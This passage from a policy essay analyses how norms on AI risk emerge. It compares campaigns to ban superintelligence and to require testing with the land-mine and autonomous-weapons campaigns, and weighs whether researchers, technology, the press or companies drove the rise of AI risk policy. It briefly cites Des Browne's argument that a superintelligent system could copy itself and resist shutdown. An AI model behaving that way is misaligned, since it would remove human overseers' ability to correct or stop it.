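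Few governments would openly reject human control, so they can all endorse it without agreeing on what it forbids. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to go further and agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Until they do, the human-control norm remains at the emergence stage, with unusually powerful supporters but very little agreement on what it requires.

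### A ban that no government has adopted

The ban on superintelligence is at the emergence stage, since no government has endorsed it and legislators' bills have not become law. Its norm entrepreneurs can now work through many organisations. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one joint appeal by groups beyond the original research community. Teachers' and actors' unions and Christian groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for human control and a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is clear democratic support. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies, many of whom work on the systems that might be slowed, made a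 joint appeal in July 2026. They did not ask for a ban, but for an international framework that could deliberately slow development.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made one of the fullest arguments for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He compares it with nuclear weapons, which he helped to manage in government, and writes that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown. Browne concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building something that nobody can control.

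His conclusion follows only if governments believe superintelligence cannot be controlled. A leader who thinks his own country could control it, and that a rival is close to building it, has a strong reason to hurry. Browne's nuclear comparison suggests the same difficulty, since governments took the danger of nuclear weapons seriously and several built them anyway.

Finnemore and Sikkink stressed that norm entrepreneurs succeed partly by naming a problem well. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it circumcision. Campaigners against superintelligence chose a frightening word for a future technology, and the Trump administration has since used it for AI in general. American voters who hear officials praise "super intelligence" in hospitals and schools may find it harder to see why anyone would want to outlaw it.

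### Whether the United States and China are critical states

American and Chinese institutions produce nearly all notable AI models, so a ban on superintelligence that left out either country would probably fail. Both are therefore critical states. For human control over nuclear weapons, the critical states also include Russia, which has taken part in none of the agreements between the United States and China.

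The testing norm depends less on the two national governments because it applies to companies. The largest American developers are based in California and want to sell in Europe, so California and the EU can impose duties on most of them even if the White House objects. This brings California close to being a critical state itself. But neither California nor the EU can do much about a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, and Congress could still override the state laws.

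AI safety campaigners would probably find it harder to manage without the United States than land-mine campaigners did, because the United States was one of many countries with land mines but produced more than half of the notable AI models in 2025. Small countries can still start a cascade that reaches the United States later. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote long before Britain and the United States did, and Finland and Norway are now among the first supporters of the Call for Control. But unlike women's suffrage, which New Zealand could secure for its own citizens, a Norwegian ban on superintelligence would not protect Norwegians from a system built in California.

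### Objections to the model

Bloomfield and other critics argue that norms remain contested and can go backwards. There are several examples in AI besides the conferences on military AI. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. Each company worried about being the only one to hold back, so the testing norm weakened where following it could put a company behind its rivals, even as publishing reports became routine.

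Finnemore and Sikkink did not treat progress as inevitable. They wrote that many norms fail before the tipping point and that new norms always have to compete with old ones. These qualifications are fair, but they make the model compatible with almost any outcome. A better test would come if 65 states, including the United States or China, adopted compulsory testing. If the model is right, other governments should then follow quickly, even where nobody at home is campaigning for it.

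Another common objection is that signing requires very little. In the Paris Call, governments and developers agreed to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But a later clause commits developers to support outside evaluators only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could satisfy that clause without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call.

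Supporters can reply that promises that are easy to make sometimes become hard to break. Companies volunteered at Seoul to publish frameworks, and within two years European and Californian law required them to. Campaigners could accuse Google of breaking its word only because it had made a commitment. This defence is strongest for the testing norm, since a missing report is easy to notice, and weak for Bessent's agreement on military AI, because there is no text to hold either government to.

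The hardest objection to answer is that the model rests mostly on successful norms. Finnemore and Sikkink drew mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, campaigns that largely won, and the one-third rule comes from a handful of such cases. Anyone who studies only successful norms will find that they emerged, reached a tipping point and spread. Finnemore and Sikkink do mention one failure, the temperance campaign, which many suffrage campaigners also organised and which never reached a tipping point. They attributed the difference to the content of the norms, since suffrage concerned equality and temperance did not obviously protect innocent people from bodily harm. But one failed campaign is too little evidence to estimate how often a norm with 30 supporting states reaches 65.

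## Comparison with land mines: a ban campaign that won

Finnemore and Sikkink took part of their evidence for the tipping point from the campaign against anti-personnel land mines. The campaign began in 1992, and five years later 122 governments signed a treaty banning the weapon. Because scholars built their theories partly from this case, it can illustrate the theories but not confirm them. The later campaign against autonomous weapons is a fairer test, because some of the same people ran it with similar methods, but against weapons that powerful governments wanted to keep.

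### From six organisations to a treaty

In the 1970s and 1980s armies and guerrillas laid mines across Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique, often without maps, and the mines kept maiming farmers and children after the fighting ended. In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. France's Handicap International fitted artificial limbs, and Britain's Mines Advisory Group cleared minefields. The others were Germany's Medico International and three American groups, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign, which more than 1,000 groups had joined by 1997. With Human Rights Watch among its founders, the campaign had a gatekeeper from the start.

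The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already restricted how armies could lay mines. Its members reviewed it in 1995 and 1996, but they decided by consensus, so any one member could block a ban. They agreed to extend the rules to civil wars and to require that mines be detectable with metal detectors. They also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and campaigners feared that armies would relabel mines to escape the definition.

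Canada then took the issue outside the convention. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a blog's history of the treaty, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. Austria wrote the first drafts, and governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States stayed out of the treaty after the other governments refused its requests for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay.

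The campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, and the 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines from their land, and they cannot opt out of any clause. The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

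### How campaigners changed the argument

The political scientist Richard Price traced the campaign's methods in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Campaigners began with shocking figures, saying that mines killed or maimed about 26,000 people a year and that more than 100 million lay in the ground. Many mine clearers later thought the second figure far too high, but the injuries were real and easy to photograph. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of the world's press.

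The campaigners also linked mines to chemical weapons, which most governments had already agreed to outlaw. Both weapons harm soldiers and children alike, so campaigners called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion". Price calls this technique grafting because it attaches a new norm to one that people already accept.

Campaigners then shifted the burden of proof by publicly asking defence ministries to explain why they needed mines, whereas critics of a weapon normally have to show that it is unlawful. Many ministries had poor answers. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), written by a retired British officer, examined 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. It concluded that the harm they caused far outweighed their limited military value. That April, 15 retired American commanders urged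 President Clinton to support a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

Price's fourth mechanism was alliance with governments. Belgium banned mines by law in 1995, and Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa helped lead the negotiations. Campaigners had observer seats in Oslo, so they could report on any delegation that tried to weaken the text.

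AI campaigners have used much the same methods. The extinction statement grafted the risk from AI onto those of nuclear war and pandemics. The 2025 statement on superintelligence shifted the burden of proof by calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe. But when campaigners ask what would be lost under a ban, companies and ministers can point to benefits such as new medicines, economic growth and military advantage. The 1,100 AI company employees and executives who asked for a way to slow development are the nearest equivalent to the retired generals. They called the technology dangerous, but the generals could also say that their armies did not need land mines.

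### Checking the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink put the number of states supporting a ban in May 1997 at 60, or about a third (32 per cent of the UN's 185 members at the time). They then wrote that 124 states ratified the treaty in December, but they confused ratifying with signing, which comes first. Governments usually ratify a treaty later, once their parliaments approve. Williams, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, counts 121 signatures and three immediate ratifications. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect and reached that number in September 1998. The error has little effect on Finnemore and Sikkink's argument, since support still doubled in seven months.

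It is harder to show that support from a third of states caused the rest to follow. In October 1996 Axworthy had set a deadline of December 1997, so every government that wanted to be at the signing ceremony had to decide by then, regardless of how many others already had. Britain and France, both producers of mines, came out for the treaty in mid-1997, just after each had elected a new government. Elections and the deadline could account for part of the cascade. Imitation probably explains much of the remainder, since many signatories had no strong campaign at home.

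The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied the land-mine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. She argues that support for such bans can spread quickly because great powers oppose them, and that campaigners and leading states engineered this spread in both cases. One reason may be that a middle-sized country gains more credit for leading a cause that the United States and Russia reject. Her argument is encouraging for campaigners whose ban can work without the great powers.

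### The states that went back to mines

For a generation, the land-mine ban looked like an internalised norm. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stockpiles, totalling more than 55 million mines, and 32 members have cleared all their known minefields. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but even the major holdouts largely avoided using land mines for years, according to Global Rift.

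Then five European members left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were out by the end of December 2025, Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report, attributes the return of mines to the Russian threat. The ministers who withdrew wanted to keep a cheap way of slowing an invasion, since the likely invader had not given up its own mines.

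Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore announced that it had "suspended" the treaty, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

These withdrawals weaken the norm life cycle theory more than the membership count suggests. The treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the theory holds that people stop debating a norm once they have internalised it, and five parliaments debated this one and voted to abandon it. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012. States that join late and partly for their reputation may also be the first to leave when their security worsens, though two cases are weak evidence. Even so, Finland kept its promise for fourteen years, much longer than OpenAI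 and Anthropic kept the safety pledges they later loosened for fear of their rivals.

The Red Cross study of 1996 now looks less conclusive too. Russian minefields did a lot to slow Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, but they mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it is hard to tell how much the banned type added. The harm is easier to measure. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and links it partly to new use and production. At least 84 per cent were civilians.

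### Why killer robots are still legal

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* reports that the people behind the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small, mostly academic group, had been warning about these weapons since 2004, but that advocacy organisations almost entirely ignored them. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and in April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots outside Parliament in London. Williams was among the campaign's founders.

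In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) tried to explain the neglect while it was still going on. She compared land mines and blinding lasers, which campaigners had taken up, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which they had not. She concluded that gatekeeper organisations matter more than norm entrepreneurs or states in deciding which weapons get campaigns. Gatekeepers have small budgets and a reputation for sober evidence to protect, and their investigators had nothing to document when a weapon had no victims. Other researchers put more weight on individual staff, who move between these organisations and favour issues that suit their expertise and careers.

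The timing of the campaign's launch supports Carpenter's emphasis on gatekeepers, but growing public concern about armed drones may also have helped.

With a gatekeeper's support, the campaigners largely repeated what had worked for land mines. Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared autonomous weapons with land mines and blinding lasers in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* and predicted that this strategy would fail. An inspector can point to a land mine in a warehouse, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes by changing only the software. Rosert and Sauer therefore think that governments cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets.

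Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, also warn against borrowing the land mine campaign's argument that the weapon is indiscriminate. The objection that a robot cannot tell a civilian from a soldier no longer holds once a robot can. They would base the case on human dignity, because better sensors would not weaken that argument. Campaigners against superintelligence run a similar risk when they argue only that nobody knows how to control it, since a company may one day announce that it knows how.

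The campaign also stayed in the CCW much longer. Land-mine campaigners left after one failed review conference in 1996, and campaigners against cluster munitions did the same in 2006. By the end of 2021, the autonomous weapons campaign had been through two conference cycles, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*.

The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Early in the week a clear majority of states backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then cut back. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning it called on states to negotiate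 an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Experts from the member states will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

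These talks do not fit the one-third rule well. By the campaign's count, 98 states, about half the UN's members, support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, yet no cascade has followed. Being open to negotiations is not the same as adopting a norm, but the 60 states of May 1997 had only declared their support as well. They also had a treaty text in preparation, a date for signing it and no need for anyone's permission. A large minority seems to set off a cascade only where willing states can go ahead alone, and the CCW gives Russia and the United States a veto.

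### Land mines and superintelligence compared

| Feature | Land mines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Superintelligence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Thousands a year, mostly civilians | Hard to identify, because outsiders seldom know whether a person chose the target | None |
| Weapon in use | For over a century | Spreading, often in partly autonomous forms | Nobody has deployed it |
| Cost of giving it up | Low, except for states that fear invasion | High for advanced armies | Possibly enormous, if anyone could control it |
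| Clarity of the ban | An explosive that a person sets off | A function found in many weapons | A level of ability that each bill defines differently |
| Verification | States report on themselves and campaigners check | Very hard, since software can change the function | Large data centres are visible, but research is easy to hide |
| Need for the great powers | Useful but not essential | Essential for most of the effect | Essential |

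The difference in victims affects negotiations as well as publicity. Raheela Bibi, a Pakistani girl, lost both hands in August 2020, when she was twelve and a mine exploded while she was playing outside with her brothers and sisters. Survivors like her can address a conference, and delegates who want to keep the weapon have to answer them. Campaigners against superintelligence can bring eminent scientists, but delegates can dispute their forecasts.

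Verification is weak under the land-mine treaty as well, but a member that hides a few thousand mines gains little and does not undo other countries' clearance work. A single hidden project that produced superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban on it, so governments would want far stronger inspections before they signed. Land-mine campaigners also needed the great powers less, because Mozambique could make its own people safer by clearing its own land, whatever the United States did.

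Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists what successful security campaigns need: high policy uncertainty, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. AI campaigners have the first three and are working on the fourth. But superintelligence differs most from land mines in what a government would lose by agreeing to a ban, which none of these conditions covers.

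Blinding lasers are a better precedent than land mines for a ban that comes before any victims. In October 1995 the same review conference that failed to ban mines prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies used them widely. Governments could agree because the ban was narrow and let them keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance. ControlAI tries something similar when it praises specialised AI and asks only for a ban on superintelligence. But companies are pursuing more general ability with the same research and computers that produce their current models, so a line between specialised AI and superintelligence would be much harder to draw. The 2024 promise by Biden and Xi to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is closer to the laser ban, since it forbids one clear use of AI that neither government wanted and does not restrict the rest of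 their AI programmes.

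## Did the research community cause the rise?

The AI researchers' influence is harder to identify than that of land-mine campaigners, who helped to write a treaty. The researchers' warnings reached governments in the same months as a hugely popular product, heavy corporate lobbying and growing rivalry between the United States and China.

Opponents sometimes attribute the most influence to the researchers. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, said that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the American debate. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes. Confidence in AI was also low in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five Western countries, even though the policy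 grants Sacks disliked went mostly to American groups.

### Four premises

The claim that the researchers caused the rise needs four premises:

1. The community held the worry, and had proposals, before 2023.
2. It had ways of reaching officials.
3. Officials took over its words, its ideas for institutions and its people.
4. Without it, the policy agenda would have looked different.

The worry is much older than the proposals. Fisher and Severini trace its modern form to Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1983 that technology would soon change too fast for human life to continue as before. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he added that the advantages of superintelligent machines were so great that people would do anything to build them first. The 2015 research agenda asked for more research, and the idea of regulating models by computing power reached ministers only in 2023.

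The community's access to officials is also well documented. Besides the fellowships, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several groups that had opened in the previous few months, including the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had met two dozen lawmakers since August. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Matsakis put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million, and Thorstad cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million. But groups that opened in the summer of 2023 cannot have caused the interest Congress had already shown in AI that spring.

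The premise about words, institutions and people has the most direct evidence. Less than two weeks after the extinction warning came out, Guterres cited it at a briefing on another subject (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). The statement had listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority, but he went further and called AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". When Ursula von der Leyen borrowed the statement's wording that September, she also proposed a global AI panel modelled on the IPCC (ANSA, 2023). By October, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*).

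Governments hired from the community too. Ian Hogarth ran the British taskforce, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on keeping AI systems under control, joined the new US AI Safety Institute. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a Daily Beast article hostile to Christiano, quotes a post saying that he saw a 50 per cent chance of doom once AI reached human-level intelligence.

The community also seems to have influenced Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action due the next week. Matheny may have exaggerated to his own staff, but VentureBeat also relays a Politico report that RAND researchers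 were important influences on the order's requirements. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) reports that Stanford's first technology ethics fellows helped to develop the same order. People who worried mainly about present harms could therefore reach the White House too, which helps explain why the order covered discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous models.

Officials can adopt a term without sharing the beliefs behind it. By November 2026 the American testing body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

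The hardest premise to show is that the policy agenda would have been different without the research community, because we can't observe 2023 without it. The best available method is to ask what else could have put the issue on the agenda and what evidence each of those causes would have left.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Better technology | Attention follows major releases in every country that has the products, and officials worry about what the products visibly do |
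| Public and media demand for drama | Officials follow the press, and the most frightening stories move them most |
| State rivalry and leaders' ambitions | Governments choose measures that help them win or look important, and drop the issue when those motives change |
| Company interest | Firms raise the alarm first and gain from the response |

### The technology

The timing fits this explanation well. Matsakis notes that AI became one of the busiest subjects in Congress after ChatGPT came out. Xian and colleagues, whose study Bruinsma and colleagues review, found that English-language coverage of generative AI jumped during major breakthroughs and policy debates.

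The events of 2026 fit even better. In June President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of position. Trump's officials disliked the people who had been warning about AI, so new abilities such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking probably persuaded them more than any campaigner did. By September Kazakhstan had signed the Call for Control, although the campaigners had little visible presence there.

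The technology does much less to explain which dangers governments noticed. China had its own chatbots in 2023, and that October its authorities published a detailed draft on AI safety. Matsakis writes that its main test required companies to sample 4,000 items from each training database and reject the database if more than 5 per cent contained "illegal and negative information". Safety here largely meant political control of content. Chinese diplomats signed the Bletchley Declaration weeks later, but the *Qiushi* essay on human survival did not appear for another three years.

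Sweden also had ChatGPT and two prominent academics who warned about AI, Olle Häggström and Max Tegmark, who had started the pause letter. Yet Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively quiet, with the EU taking the lead on rules. In Britain, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote on 7 June, eight days after the statement, that the claims about extinction "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action.

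These comparisons suggest that ChatGPT made governments pay attention to AI, and that people who already had a theory of catastrophe influenced what some governments feared. The evidence is imperfect because Britain also had Google DeepMind and a prime minister who liked technology. The same distinction between attracting attention and shaping fears applies to the incidents of 2026. Officials could have treated the Hugging Face breach as only a case of poor computer security, but the UN panel also considered an explanation from the literature on loss of control.

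### The public, the press and Congress

The best measurements of who leads whom are in Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected 4.9 million tweets carrying the AI hashtag, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify whether each text discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and a text could fall under more than one heading.

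Schiff then used two kinds of statistical model on the weekly totals. The first, ARIMA, accounts for the trend in each series and tests, for two groups at a time, whether they tend to be busy in the same weeks. The second, vector autoregression, includes all three groups and tests whether one group's activity predicts another's over the following two weeks.

The table gives the ARIMA results for Congress. Each figure shows how much members' weekly tweets rise, relative to their average, when the other group's output rises by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change.

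| Subject of the tweets | When the public tweets more | When the *New York Times* publishes more |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 13.1% |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1% (not significant) | 13.6% (not significant) |
| Competition | 3.7% (not significant) | 3.7% (not significant) |

Congress had little influence on public attention in return, since a busy week in Congress went with only 2.4 per cent more public tweets. In the vector model, public attention explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention, and the newspaper's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

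Members of Congress averaged fewer than seven tweets about AI a week, so a 22 per cent rise means only one or two more. People who tweet with an AI hashtag are mostly enthusiasts and professionals, and Schiff's models leave out events that might have prompted everyone to tweet at once. He warns against treating the results as proof of cause. His data end three years before ChatGPT and have no category for catastrophe, so they offer only a rough test of the media explanation for 2023.

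In Schiff's data, the share of AI tweets by members of Congress that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, and the share that mentioned competition rose to about a quarter. Neither the public nor the press significantly predicted these rises. Legislators must have picked up the subjects somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are experts, staff and interest groups. The research community later used this channel, though Schiff did not measure it.

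The press did not always prefer frightening stories either. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which mainstream media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI, partly out of national pride in the industry. In 2026 the press and social media clearly did contribute to the rise. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Jacob Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had not achieved. But former insiders such as Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had already given similar warnings, and in 2025 two researchers had published a book with an about equally dramatic title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that Coxon's post was a last straw after growing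 unease about how fast AI was advancing.

### Rivalry and ambition

The Institute for Government, a British think tank, suggested that Sunak, with less than a year left in office, may have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and perhaps as a welcome distraction. That would explain why he hurried to hold a summit, but not why he focused it on catastrophic risk. He could have gathered the same leaders to discuss AI and economic growth, as France largely did in 2025. Instead he took up a concern that researchers and company heads had already put forward.

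Rivalry with China explains a good deal of American policy, including the chip controls and the reluctance to slow down. It should also have made policymakers less receptive to catastrophic risk, as it did after 2024. Some critics think the research community helped create the rivalry. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to Biden's White House to promote the idea of an arms race. Matheny's remark about export controls gives the charge some support. However, Schiff's data show that talk of competition in Congress was rising from 2017, two years before Matheny's first Washington think tank, CSET, opened, so the community may have encouraged the idea of an arms race but did not start it.

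### The case that companies wanted the alarm

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI company leaders gained from announcing that their technology might end civilisation. Industries under threat normally deny that their products are dangerous. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a meeting in December 1953 where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Even the nuclear industry plays down its disasters.

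In early 2023 EU politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes, all problems with products already on sale. Warnings of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the AI companies could control what they had built. Elon Musk and other executives signed the call for a pause in AI development that March, but none of them paused.

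According to Kayser-Bril, official documents on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. By September 2023 von der Leyen was repeating the companies' warning, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept using it than that they conspired.

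The events of autumn 2026 strengthened the argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money so quickly that they now had a financial reason to slow down. After Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would not take the company public that year, citing safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down and suggested letting the largest firms coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen regard this as the start of a cartel, and point to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a body to write their own standards. A draft presidential order calling for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier companies had been circulating before the resignation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

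The researchers and the companies may also overlap too much to count as separate groups. Talking Points Memo's editor, Josh Marshall, observes in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (October 2026) that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people warning about it. VentureBeat gives the example of Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) concludes that these movements receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

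### Replies to the company-interest argument

Companies cannot have invented the worry, since Vinge and Bostrom published their arguments before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Officials also knew of it earlier than Kayser-Bril's account implies, in Washington by 2016 and in London by 2021. But companies could still have found the existing idea useful. Officials took it much more seriously once company heads endorsed it, so why it succeeded remains an open question.

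Many firms also fought binding rules such as SB 1047, and their lobbying made some headway. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once been alarmed, told Politico that to legislate he "would need to know what is the threat", according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The firms' opposition to SB 1047 counts strongly against the investor Marc Andreessen's accusation that chief executives want regulation that keeps out competitors, but much less against Kayser-Bril's view that companies wanted alarm without binding rules.

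Two other facts are stronger evidence against Kayser-Bril's version. The alarm led the EU to add duties for the most powerful models, and these duties fall on the companies that had signed the warning. The industry also never agreed on the story. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", although Meta had as much to gain from distracting regulators as anyone. If the companies had planned to use fear to avoid regulation, they had lost control of the plan by June 2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation were by then complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

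Some people also gave up money to speak. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon's Anthropic shares would have vested two months after he left, but that he still owned shares in OpenAI. One employee's sincerity is weak evidence of his employer's motives. The 1,100 employees and executives who asked for a way to slow development are better evidence that people in the industry were sincerely concerned, although a sincere concern can also serve the interests of those who hold it.

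The argument from company interest is strongest as an explanation of how governments responded. Ministers met the company heads, took their warning seriously and chose measures the companies could accept. The same thing happened on 29 September 2026, when the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

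### Why success stories mislead

Most accounts of the rise of AI risk suffer from selection bias, because people began writing them after the issue had risen. For example, suppose that 100 neighbourhoods ask for speed humps outside their schools and five get them. A researcher visits those five, finds a determined parent in each, and concludes that determined parents get results. But if 60 of the other 95 neighbourhoods also had a determined parent, only 5 of the 65 neighbourhoods with one got humps. Determination may still matter, since no neighbourhood without such a parent got humps, but the researcher could not have learned from the five successes how rarely it works.

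Failed campaigns are harder to find, but there are some good examples. The campaign against infant male circumcision, another case in Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes*, had committed activists who could describe the practice as bodily harm to a vulnerable group, but the large human rights organisations did not take up the cause.

Nanotechnology is a closer comparison. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which warned that tiny self-copying machines might one day consume the living world. Drexler was an able issue entrepreneur who wrote well and helped to found an institute to prepare for the technology. Governments later funded nanotechnology generously, but in 2004 Britain's leading scientific academies reviewed the danger and saw no sign that anybody could build such machines. The danger soon dropped out of official discussion.

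| Case | Able entrepreneurs | Something people could see | Did officials take up the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2004 | Yes | No | They examined it and set it aside |
| AI, 2014 to 2022 | Yes | Little that alarmed the public | Briefly, mainly in Britain |
| AI in China, 2023 | Few who could campaign openly | Chatbots | They signed the Bletchley Declaration, but domestic rules concerned content |
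| AI in Sweden, 2023 | Two prominent academics | ChatGPT | Politicians were mostly quiet |
| AI in Britain, 2023 | Yes, with access to ministers | ChatGPT | Yes |

Five cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove a rule, and the Chinese and Swedish governments differ from the British one in many other ways. Still, the row for 2014 to 2022 suggests that the researchers did not cause the rise alone. The same people made much the same argument for eight years, with growing budgets, and governments did little until the public had a product to try. The Swedish row suggests that the technology was not the only cause either.
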